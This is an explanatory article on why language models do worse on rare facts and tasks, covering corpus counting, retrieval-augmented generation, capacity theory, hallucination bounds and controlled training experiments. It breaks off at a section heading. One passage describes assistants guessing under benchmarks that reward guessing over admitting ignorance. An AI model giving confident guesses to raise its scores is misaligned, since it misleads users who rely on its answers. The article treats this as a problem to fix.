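# How language models perform on tasks that are rare in their training data, and how far retrieval helps

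## Pre-training, rare knowledge and retrieval: the background

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots and coding assistants rely on this ability. Nearly everything a model can report about the world comes from its training text, which covers the world very unevenly. Paris and the programming language Python appear millions of times, while a village in Moldova or an abandoned software package appears perhaps twice. Models answer questions about Paris much better than questions about the village. The main remedy that needs no further training is to look up the missing material and put it in the model's input along with the question.

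### How text becomes knowledge in a model

*Pre-training* is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model works through trillions of words of web pages, books and code, predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one). A training program scores each prediction by its *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the text reads "Dante was born in Florence" and the model gave "Florence" a probability of 1 in 100, the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. At 1 in 2, it would be about 0.7. The program then works out which small change to each of the model's *parameters* (the numbers inside it that training adjusts, often billions of them) would have lowered the loss, and makes that change. "Florence" becomes more likely after those words because many parameters have each changed slightly, not because Dante's birthplace has been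 entered in a table, and the same parameters are also used to predict every other sentence in the corpus.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) report in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* that each training step containing a fact raises its probability, and that forgetting during later steps reverses part of the gain. Training therefore keeps raising the probability of a fact that recurs often, while a fact that occurs only twice in the corpus gets two increases, followed by a very long stretch of training on other text during which the gain fades.

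A model that answers from its parameters alone is working *closed-book*. A wrong closed-book answer does not prove that the fact is missing from the parameters, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. They cut a Wikipedia passage off just before the answer and had the model complete it, or replaced the last sentence with a direct question. If more than half of the gradable answers to either task are right, the fact counts as *encoded*. To count as *recalled* (they write "known"), it must pass the same threshold on each of four questions asked without the passage. For instance, two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and two ask the reverse, where Oasis first played. The test infers storage from the model's answers without examining its internals,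 and this inference is reasonable only because they picked facts that are hard to guess from the passage.

### Why most things in a corpus are rare

In a long text, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. This pattern is called Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. It is a power law, meaning that a word's frequency falls as a fixed power of its rank. According to *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026), it holds approximately in almost all languages.

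If the most common word in a corpus occurs a million times and the word at rank r occurs 1,000,000/r times, rounded down, then the words from rank 500,001 to rank 1,000,000 occur once each. That is half of the million distinct words. *Types, Tokens, and Hapaxes* (2019) gives the general share of distinct words that appear exactly n times as 1/n − 1/(n+1). The first ten terms add up to 10/11, so about 91% of the vocabulary occurs ten times or fewer. These 909,000 rare words fill only 14% of the corpus, which is about 14 million words long, while the hundred most common words fill 37%. Rare words and names are therefore most of what there is to learn but a small part of what the model reads. People call them the *long tail*, a term that also covers facts and tasks.

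The shares above are rough, because real text doesn't follow 1/r exactly. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion into the Adjacent Possible* (2018) reports that in a large collection of books, the counts of very rare words fall off more steeply. Even so, the tail is long. Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (2006) reported counts from a trillion words of text, and 13.6 million distinct words remained after the company removed those that occurred fewer than 200 times.

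The origin of Zipf's law in language is still unsettled. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, proposes that it arises from two things together: word classes differ greatly in size (there are few articles and many nouns), and words differ in how specific their meanings are. In a computer simulation, neither produced the law alone. There is also a simpler reason to expect skew in web text. Visits to web pages, scientific citations and the sizes of cities follow similar laws, and people write a great deal about the few things that many people attend to.

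Facts are harder to count than words, but they show the same pattern. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as a heavy-tailed distribution in which a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. It also notes that the tail has no agreed definition. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, uses a very strict cut-off, drawing its tail from names that occur exactly once in the pre-training text.

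### Four things that can be rare

"Rare" can describe a name, a fact, a type of task, or the way someone poses a task. An invented example helps distinguish these. A sports centre stores its court bookings with a small software library called Tidemark, whose `coalesce_spans` function joins bookings that are close together.

The name `coalesce_spans` is rare, occurring on a handful of pages. Its `gap` setting, the longest pause the function will bridge, is in seconds, and this fact is also rare, appearing in one line of the manual. If Tidemark's programmer had named the function `merge`, the name would be among the most common in programming, but the fact about seconds would be just as rare.

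The type of task, however, is common. Joining overlapping intervals is a standard exercise in programming courses, so its *task frequency*, the share of the training text made up of instances of the task, is high for a programming task. Converting Tidemark's old file format to its new one would be a rare task. Finally, the *formulation* is the wording, notation or language in which someone poses a problem. The formulation is ordinary if the centre wants the bookings joined in Python, but rare if it wants them joined in Tidemark's own query language, because that notation is almost absent from the corpus even though the steps of the solution are the same.

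A single request can combine a very familiar task with a rare name, a rare fact and a rare formulation, so a model can get the logic right but still write the wrong function call.

### How researchers measure rarity

When developers publish their training text, researchers can count how often a string appears in it, but the size of the text makes this difficult. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) handles this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a string are next to one another in the list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. This takes about 20 milliseconds on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The indexes cover 5 trillion tokens of open text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the index to less than half the size of the text and applies it to 46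 terabytes, including web pages gathered in early 2025.

Searching for exact strings is only a rough way to count mentions, though. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football club "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds mentions of the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled every mention in English Wikipedia, more than seven million in all, with the person, place or thing it refers to. Precision stayed above 97% when they used these labels to retrieve passages about a given entity, but fell as low as 27% with string search. Duplicates also distort counts. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile, a widely used open corpus, were duplicates.

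In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) estimated how often a fact appears in training data by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is noisy. When they read 300 such documents, drawn for trivia questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. It is still better than counting the subject or the answer alone, since neither of those counts correlated with accuracy for facts with fewer than five shared documents. Types of task are harder to count than facts, because no string search will find every passage that, for example, merges overlapping intervals.

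Most developers keep their training text secret, so researchers studying their models instead use a *popularity proxy*, a public count such as Wikipedia page views or, for programming languages, the number of code repositories. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024), which tested GPT and Gemini models, counted the web documents in which a pair of terms appears together. One reason to trust such proxies is that Kandpal and colleagues' counts ranked trivia questions in nearly the same order across five open corpora (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means identical order).

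Page views are a less reliable proxy. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared them with true counts in the 7.4 trillion tokens behind OLMo, a model family with fully open training data. Across 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, the average rank correlation was 0.76, but among the 200 rarest names of each type it was 0.10. Some of the drop occurs because correlations shrink within any narrow range, and among the 200 most common names the figure was only 0.41. Still, a correlation of 0.10 means that page views hardly sort the rare names, which are the ones of most interest. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models assign to a name, whereas *Popular Knowledge Propagates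 More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found about 0.34 between page views and a name's frequency in a sample of Wikipedia articles. A proxy can separate famous names from obscure ones, but it is not reliable for much finer distinctions.

Each kind of evidence about the effect of rarity has limits. Theory and purpose-built training experiments can show that rarity by itself causes errors, but mostly in models and texts much simpler than real ones. Corpus counts and tests of finished models deal with real systems but yield only correlations, and a rare fact may also be difficult for some other reason. Testing a model on a common and a rare form of the same problem keeps the problem's difficulty constant, but worse performance on the rare form could be due to its rarity or to some other unfamiliar feature.

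### Retrieval-augmented generation

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the remedy its name, usually shortened to RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A RAG system searches a collection for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, the model's input, before the model answers. The *retriever* finds the passages, and the *reader* is the language model that answers with them.

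Suppose a programmer at the sports centre asks how to use `coalesce_spans` to merge bookings less than 15 minutes apart. A model answering without looking anything up might well suggest `gap=15`, which looks natural but is wrong.

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the centre's software manuals into passages, or chunks, say 10,000 of them. (Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words.) The program then builds an index in one of two basic ways.

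A keyword index records which words occur in which chunk. The standard formula for scoring chunks from it is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. BM25 gives each word of the question a weight that grows with its rarity: if n of the N chunks contain the word, the weight is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)). If `coalesce_spans` is in 4 of 10,000 chunks, "merge" in 400 and "the" in 9,900, their weights are 7.7, 3.2 and 0.01. BM25 then multiplies each weight by a factor that rises with the word's count in the chunk but soon levels off. This factor is lower for long chunks. The chunk's score is the sum of these products over the question's words. A rare name is a handicap in pre-training, but it helps here because few chunks contain it.

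An embedding index stores each chunk as a vector, a long list of numbers. A second neural network produces these vectors so that texts on similar subjects get similar ones. The same network, or a related one, converts the question into a vector, and the chunk's score is typically the inner product of the two vectors, computed by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. This can match "merge bookings" with a chunk that mentions only "joining adjacent reservations", even though the two phrases share no words for BM25 to match.

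The retriever then takes the k highest-scoring chunks, perhaps five. If the manual's entry for `coalesce_spans` is among them, the prompt now contains the line about seconds, and the reader only has to multiply 15 by 60 to answer `gap=900`. The *hit rate* is the share of questions for which the retriever returns a chunk that contains the needed information. It can be higher or lower than the share of right answers, because the reader can misuse a good chunk or answer correctly without one. On a set of real search questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Retrievers miss for reasons that depend on the collection and the question.

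That original system differs from most systems that now share its name. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the reader together, and weighted the reader's predictions by how well each passage matched the question. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the form common today, in which an embedding model and a vector database pick the chunks, a program pastes them into the prompt, and the language model plays no part in the search.

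Either way, the passage doesn't change the reader's parameters. Using examples or instructions from the prompt in this way is called *in-context learning*, and it lasts only as long as the prompt does. Developers who want the manuals in the parameters can use *continued pre-training*, which is more next-word training of a finished model on text from one domain. Or they can let the model look things up itself as an *agent*, a model that works in a loop with tools such as search, file editing and running code. An agent could search the Tidemark manual and, if the search failed, run `coalesce_spans` on two bookings ten minutes apart. With `gap=15` they would stay separate, which would reveal the error.

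## Why rare material is learned last: theory and training experiments

Models learn rare material slowly because they make small gains and then forget. This doesn't explain why a larger model learns more of it from the same text, or show whether a small model would eventually learn it by training on more text. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) addresses both questions, first through the mathematics of a very small network and then in real pre-training runs.

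### What a network of limited width keeps

The *width* of a neural network layer is the length of the list of numbers it outputs. Huang and colleagues study one of the simplest networks in which width can be too small. It compresses a long list of random numbers into N numbers, then uses those to compute the answer to whichever task the example belongs to. Each task's answer depends on particular weighted sums of the input, called the task's *features*. A feature's strength, λ, is the squared error that ignoring it adds on that task. The tasks have no features in common, and a network of width N has room for only N features, so learning one task's features leaves less room for those of the others.

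Training lowers the average error over all examples. If a task makes up a share π of the examples, and ignoring one of its features raises the error by λ on those examples only, the average error rises by π × λ. This product is the feature's *utility*. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the largest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

Suppose one task makes up 99% of the examples and another 1%, and both have features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. This is lower than the utility of the common task's ninth feature (0.99/81 = 0.0122) but higher than that of its tenth (0.99/100 = 0.0099). A network with room for nine features or fewer therefore uses them all for the common task, and the rare task gets its first feature at width 10. The rare task's second feature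 has a utility of 0.0025. The common task's first nineteen features all have a higher utility than that (the nineteenth has 0.99/361 = 0.0027), so the rare task doesn't get its second feature until width 21.

| Width | Features kept, common task | Features kept, rare task | Common task's signal missing | Rare task's signal missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 6% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 6% | 39% |
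| 21 | 19 | 2 | 3% | 24% |
| 32 | 29 | 3 | 2% | 17% |

(The missing signal is the total strength of the ignored features as a share of the total strength of all the task's features.)

At width 9, the network does no better on the rare task than if it always gave the average answer, because it trained on a mixture of tasks. If it had trained on the rare task alone, it would have kept nine of the task's features and missed only 6% of the signal.

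Huang and colleagues define a rare feature's *critical width* as the smallest width N at which the network represents the feature. This is the smallest N at which the Nth-largest utility among the common tasks is no greater than the rare feature's utility. In this example, a task that makes up 1 example in 10,000 has a critical width of 100, and a task a hundred times rarer needs a network ten times as wide. The exact ratio depends on how fast the strengths fall off. Making a task more common also reduces the width it needs, and Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a wanted task may take fewer resources than enlarging the model.

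### How common tasks erase a rare one

The utility rule describes what a network has learned by the end of training. During training, even a narrow network moves towards learning the rare task each time it trains on a rare example, which raises the question of whether that progress lasts.

A network of width 1 computes a single weighted sum. If it is trained on two tasks with one feature each, that sum can match the common task's feature, the rare task's feature, or a blend of the two. Let θ be the angle between the sum's weights and the common feature, so that at θ = 0 the network has learned nothing of the rare task. A training step on a common example shrinks θ by about η sin 2θ, where η is the step size, and a step on a rare example increases it by the same amount. For small angles sin 2θ is about 2θ, so each common step multiplies θ by about 1 − 2η. After G common steps in a row, a fraction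 of about (1 − 2η)^G remains of what the rare example contributed. With η = 0.01, about 82% remains after 10 steps and 13% after 100. After 1,000 steps only about two billionths remain, so the network starts almost from scratch on the next rare example.

Extra width helps in two ways. Past the critical width, the network can store the rare feature in capacity that the common tasks don't need, so dropping the feature would no longer lower the average error. The common tasks also push on the network less, because they change it only through the part of their signal that it has not yet captured. If δ is that uncaptured part and μ is the largest utility among the common tasks, their combined push is at most 2√(μδ). If extra width reduces δ to a hundredth of its value, this bound falls to a tenth.

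### Tests in a toy mixture and in OLMo

Huang and colleagues trained networks of this kind for 100,000 steps on mixtures of 32 tasks whose frequencies followed power laws, as word frequencies roughly do. The tasks each network learned closely matched those predicted by the utility rule. In the simplest version, every task had a single feature, so learning the kth most frequent task should require a width of k, and the trained networks matched this prediction almost exactly. When networks of six widths were trained ten times as long on the same mixtures, they still did not learn the tasks beyond their capacity.

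Learning order depended on a feature's strength as well as its frequency, because utility depends on both. In mixtures where the rarer tasks were also more complicated, with their signal spread over more features, models learned some features of a rare task before the weaker features of more frequent tasks.

They then varied the gap between exposures to a task while holding its frequency fixed. They withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps, then delivered all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned the task from each batch and forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving. Longer gaps hurt learning at every width, but much more in the narrow networks.

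Because a linear network trained on separate tasks is very different from a language model, the second set of tests used OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. These were trained on up to 210 billion tokens of the open Dolma corpus, with invented tasks mixed into the text. Huang and colleagues picked 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by one of two arbitrary label words, depending on whether the first token's number is smaller than the second's. In the addition task, two tokens are followed by the token whose number is the sum of their numbers, less 100 if the sum reaches 100. Ordinary text contains no information about these numbers. Each task has 10,000 pairs and the models trained on only half, so a model that does well on the other half has learned the hidden structure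 rather than just memorised pairs.

The frequencies ranged from roughly 1,000 instances in each batch of training text down to one instance every ten batches. In the comparison runs, each batch held about 4 million tokens and a full run had 50,000 batches, so at the lowest frequency a full run contained only about 5,000 instances.

Larger models learned rarer versions of both tasks. At 10 to 100 instances per batch, models of every size had about the same loss on the comparison task once they reached the same loss on ordinary text, so larger models only learned faster. At one instance per batch, the small models fell behind one after another, and each levelled off at its own, higher loss. The larger models stayed ahead even when every size got the same computing budget, which let small models train on far more text. Some runs kept the total number of instances the same but delivered N of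 them together every N batches, for N from 1 to 100. Loss was higher when the gaps were larger.

The measurement I find closest to the proposed mechanism concerns the neurons that carry the comparison task.

Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, measured how closely the update from ordinary text matched the update the task needed in those neurons. In the 1-billion-parameter model the similarity was about 0.0001, so ordinary text did not interfere with learning the task. In the 20-million-parameter model it averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, as ordinary text repeatedly disrupted the task's neurons.

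Huang and colleagues offer this as one of several explanations for larger models' advantage, along with what a network can represent and how efficiently it uses its data. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained well past the usual length. Their invented tasks were about as frequent as tasks that OLMo learns from its corpus, so extremely rare tasks remain untested. Nobody knows the critical width of a real task in a 2026 model.

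The theory also gives every invented task its own features, so rare tasks have no overlap with common ones. Real rare tasks can have a lot. Converting Tidemark's old files to the new format is a rare task, but most of its steps (reading a file, renaming fields, writing the result) are common. The theory is therefore probably too pessimistic about real rare tasks. Experiments are needed to show how much learning common material helps with rare material, and the evidence from invented facts, discussed later, is mixed.

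### Facts that no rule can supply

The comparison task has a hidden rule, so a model that has seen enough examples can handle pairs it has never seen. Arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no rule. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derived a minimum error rate for such facts, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that answer questions and may decline to answer. The minimum holds for any learning method and model size, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

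Kalai and colleagues build on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose that a corpus states birthdays 100 million times, and that 20 million of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. They call this 20% the *singleton rate*. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus doesn't contain that birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text of the same kind would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the original corpus.

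A *base model*, which has had pre-training only, imitates its corpus. It therefore states birthdays for such people about as often as real text does, and since it has nothing to go on, it is wrong 364 times out of 365. With N statements in the corpus and a singleton rate of s, the result for birthdays is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For N = 100 million and s = 0.2, the two middle terms are 0.005 and 0.015, so the error rate is at least 18% minus δ, which measures miscalibration. This bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues give a method with δ = 0 whose error rate is at most 20.1% for the same values. With only a million statements, the middle terms add up to more, and the bound falls below 8%.

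In the proof, a model may perfectly remember every fact it saw only once. Once-seen facts are used to estimate how many people the corpus never covered, and the errors fall on those people. The rate is a share of statements, not of distinct people. In the idealised corpus of a million distinct words described earlier, half of the words occur once, but they make up only 3.6% of the running text. If birthdays were skewed the same way, the minimum error rate would be near 3.6%, although a user who asks mostly about obscure people would run into far more errors.

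A larger δ lowers the minimum error rate. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the answers it rates as likely (above 1 in 364) and the share of real text that those answers make up. A model could say "I don't know" about every person missing from its corpus and make no errors. But if real text always gives a date in such places, the model is putting 20% of its probability on words that never appear there, so δ is 0.2 and the minimum falls to zero. Pre-training discourages such answers, because the model's loss is very high wherever the text gives a date. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that these errors are inevitable only for base models. In *post-training*, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, developers can give up some calibration in return for fewer errors. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports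 an experiment in which deliberately shifting probability towards well-learned facts reduced the rate of invented ones.

Assistants still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that scheme, a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

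None of this explains errors about facts that a corpus repeats. Kalai and Vempala note that publication titles usually appear on several pages, so statistics alone do not force a model to invent references. They mention limited capacity as one possible cause, and the competition for width is relevant here. Statistics sets a minimum error rate for facts the corpus never covered, while forgetting and competition affect facts it covered a few times.

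### Experiments that control exposure

Training on invented facts lets researchers know exactly how often a model has seen each one. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models (44 million parameters) on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. The models first quickly learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces were common. Their performance then plateaued at the best level possible without knowing anything about individuals. Finally, they began to learn facts about each person, such as where that person was born. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data.

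During the stall, the models were learning to use attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words, to refer back to a person's name when an attribute was due. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by giving a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the stall, which made the stall disappear. The stall was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, apparently because a few frequent people are enough for the model to learn attention patterns that work for everyone. After the stall, this uneven distribution slowed learning, since knowledge of the whole population grew at the pace of its least frequent members. As soon as the models had learned anything about individuals, they also began to give overconfident answers about people who were not in their training data, much as one would expect from Kalai and Vempala's argument.

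In an earlier experiment, *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) continued the training of four existing models, two T5 and two LLaMA-2, on 46 million facts from the public database Wikidata. Of the 10.5 million names in those facts, over 4 million occurred only once or twice. Although the training program sampled difficult facts (those with a high loss) more often, all four models were worse on rare names and rare relations than on popular ones. The larger T5 beat the smaller one on rare material, especially rare relations, but LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters was hardly better there than with 7 billion. The theory of Huang and colleagues might suggest a larger gain for LLaMA-2, but these two models differ in size by only a factor of about two, while Huang and colleagues tested a thousandfold range.

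Within a single training run, models also don't learn facts strictly from most to least common. Gottesman and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and found that it forgot some facts that occur more than a thousand times in the training data while it learned some that occur ten times or fewer.

Repeating a fact in the same words is also not enough for a model to learn to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote one six-sentence biography for each, always in the same order: birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer, place of work. After pre-training, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each attribute. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of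 …?") and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was 9.7%, and most of that came from birth dates, which always followed the name directly. A 682-million-parameter model trained on every biography 1,350 times did no better.

Accuracy rose from 9.7% to 96.6% when each person had five biographies, each worded differently and with its sentences in a different order. Five rewordings in the original sentence order raised it only to 41%, and five shuffles without rewording raised it to 70%.

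To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's attributes from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In the model that had seen one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before it, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to all the earlier text, as in "born on this date, studied at that university, therefore works here". A question that contains only the name lacks those cues. In the model trained on varied biographies, the classifier could read all six attributes almost as soon as the name appeared. The single-biography model stores facts that it cannot recall from the name alone, and Calderon and colleagues report a similar gap between encoding and recall in large models.

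Mixing questions about half of the people into the pre-training data, along with the biographies, also avoided the problem. The model then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even with only one biography per person.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) gives newer evidence from finished Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which learned new facts through further training. When the models trained on one repeated statement per fact, their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading, which accepts roughly correct answers, than under strict grading. Training on varied examples led to higher strict scores on questions that required the models to apply a fact or combine it with others. Rare facts are therefore probably harder to learn both because the model gets few updates on them and because it sees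 them in few wordings. A fact on two web pages has at most two wordings, or one if the second page copied the first.

Common material can partly make up for this. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave varied biographies to only some people, whom they called celebrities, accuracy also rose significantly for people with a single biography. This fits the findings of Zucchet and colleagues, whose models developed their mechanism for recalling facts from the people who appeared most often in training.

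The borrowing has limits, and language is a sharp one. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added 2,048 invented facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, to the pre-training text of models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages, always in varied wordings. With no exposures, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was about chance, and it rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each further sighting added less than the one before. (Real pre-training text is harder to control. When Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, edited the documents that matched a test item and retrained on them, they found that existing ways of picking out relevant documents do not fully explain what a model can do.)

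Gaber and colleagues then estimated how much an exposure in one language helps a model answer in the other. In the smaller model, an exposure in the other language helped 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question for English and Arabic, and 1.9% as much for English and Russian. At 0.9%, a hundred Arabic mentions help with an English question about as much as one English mention. The larger model reached 5.9%. These figures are approximate because the estimate fits a straight line to a curve that flattens, but the gap between same-language and cross-language exposures is far too large for that to matter.

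The gap can appear without any difference in grammar or script. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the number assigned to each token. The model learned both copies well, but transfer between them was about zero. Transfer rose to 82.7% when they tied half of each token's internal representation to that of its twin, but only to 8.6% when they tied a fifth. For real languages, they replaced each Arabic word with an English counterpart from a dictionary before training. An exposure in the other language was then worth 12.6% of a native one, fourteen times as much as before.

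## Counts of training documents and tests of what finished models know

In experiments with invented facts, researchers can control how often a small model sees each one. For large models trained on real text, the closest substitute is to count how often the text covers a fact and compare that count with the model's answers. Several teams did this or something similar in 2022 and 2023, and the usual interpretation was that models lack the capacity to learn most rare facts. Tests from 2026 suggest instead that the largest models store many rare facts but often fail to produce them when asked.

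### Documents per question

Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. They first used a program that links names to database entries to find every name in 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then ran the program on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and the real searches in Natural Questions. If a question contained several names, they used the one that shared the most documents with the answer.

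The researchers tested two families of models whose developers had published the training text, BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion). Each prompt had four solved examples followed by the test question, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

In every model, accuracy rose with the number of training documents that covered a question. The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents covered the question, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Larger models were also more accurate, even on well-covered questions. On questions covered by more than 100,000 documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

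The rarest facts are missing from these results. Most TriviaQA questions are about things covered by 100 to 100,000 documents. Kandpal and colleagues also dropped every question with a count of zero, because they thought a zero was probably a labelling error.

Rare questions might also be harder for reasons other than rarity. To check, Kandpal and colleagues measured human accuracy on Natural Questions by scoring one annotator's answer against those of four others. People did best on the questions with the fewest related training documents, where the models did worst. However, the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The result therefore suggests that rare questions are no harder to answer from a page, but it is weak evidence about how hard they are to answer from memory.

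Their retraining experiment is better evidence. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of English web pages. Then they grouped trivia questions by how many documents covered them (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), took 100 questions from each group, deleted every document that covered any of those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that many documents had covered, so the first model had learned those answers from the deleted documents.

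On questions that had few documents before the deletion, the two models were about equally bad. The first model already had low accuracy on these questions, so the experiment establishes a causal effect for common facts but provides little evidence about rare ones. The deletion also removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse at everything.

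### How large a model would have to be

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a language model would need more than 10^18 (a quintillion) parameters to answer questions about rare facts as accurately as people, or as a strong system trained specifically for the task. They took the questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy on them against the logarithm of model size. The points fell almost on a straight line (R² = 0.98), which means that every tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points. They extended this line to get their estimate.

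The estimate of one quintillion parameters is nearly seven orders of magnitude above the largest BLOOM model, while the models used to fit the trend line span only two and a half. The paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, one quadrillion, and other models and question sets gave different sizes. The estimate also assumes that only size changes, so the larger model would train on the same amount of text as BLOOM and would still have to answer without first working through the question.

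Kandpal and colleagues argued that enlarging a corpus by a moderate factor, such as five, usually brings only small gains. They also expected little from adding another large web corpus, which would mostly repeat the first because these corpora cover the same facts in similar proportions.

Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their sizes, so outsiders can't place those models on such a line. One estimate, worked backwards from accuracy on factual questions, is that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions that estimate and proposes changes to the test questions and scoring. Even if the estimate were right, GPT-5.5 would be about 100,000 times smaller than the quintillion-parameter model.

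### Common and uncommon numbers

A model has to learn each person's birthplace separately, but multiplication follows a rule, and a model that has learned the rule should compute 23 × 18 about as accurately as 24 × 18. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from the GPT-Neo family. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus. Then they had the model multiply numbers up to about 100 by each number from 1 to 50.

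They ranked the first numbers in the problems by how often they appeared in the training data, then measured the difference in accuracy between the most frequent tenth and the least frequent tenth. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of all the multiplications right, and the difference was 77.6 percentage points. It must therefore have got at least 77.6% right for the most frequent numbers and at most 22.4% for the least frequent. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right overall, and the difference was 16.8 points.

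More examples in the prompt helped mainly with numbers that were frequent in the training data. In a harder version of the multiplication test, Razeghi and colleagues replaced "times" with "#", so the model had to work out the operation from the examples. Increasing the examples from 2 to 16 raised accuracy from 3.1% to 11.0%, and the accuracy gap between frequent and infrequent numbers grew from 14 to 40 percentage points.

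Even the rarest of these numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, so they are infrequent only relative to the others. The frequent numbers may also be easier to multiply. The most common numbers below 100 are presumably the single digits and round numbers such as 10 and 20, which are the easiest to multiply regardless of a model's training data. That would explain a good part of the 77.6-point difference, although it doesn't obviously explain why GPT-J was more than 20 points better with 24 than with 23.

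Results on one task suggest that frequency matters less when a model has learned the rule. To convert decades to years, GPT-J only had to add a zero to the end of the number. Given eight examples, it was almost perfect, and the gap in accuracy between frequent and infrequent numbers nearly disappeared.

*Pythia* (2023) repeated the test at successive points in the training of models that differ in size but share an architecture and training data. Accuracy correlated with a number's frequency only in the larger models, presumably because the small ones got nearly everything wrong.

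### Popularity in place of counts

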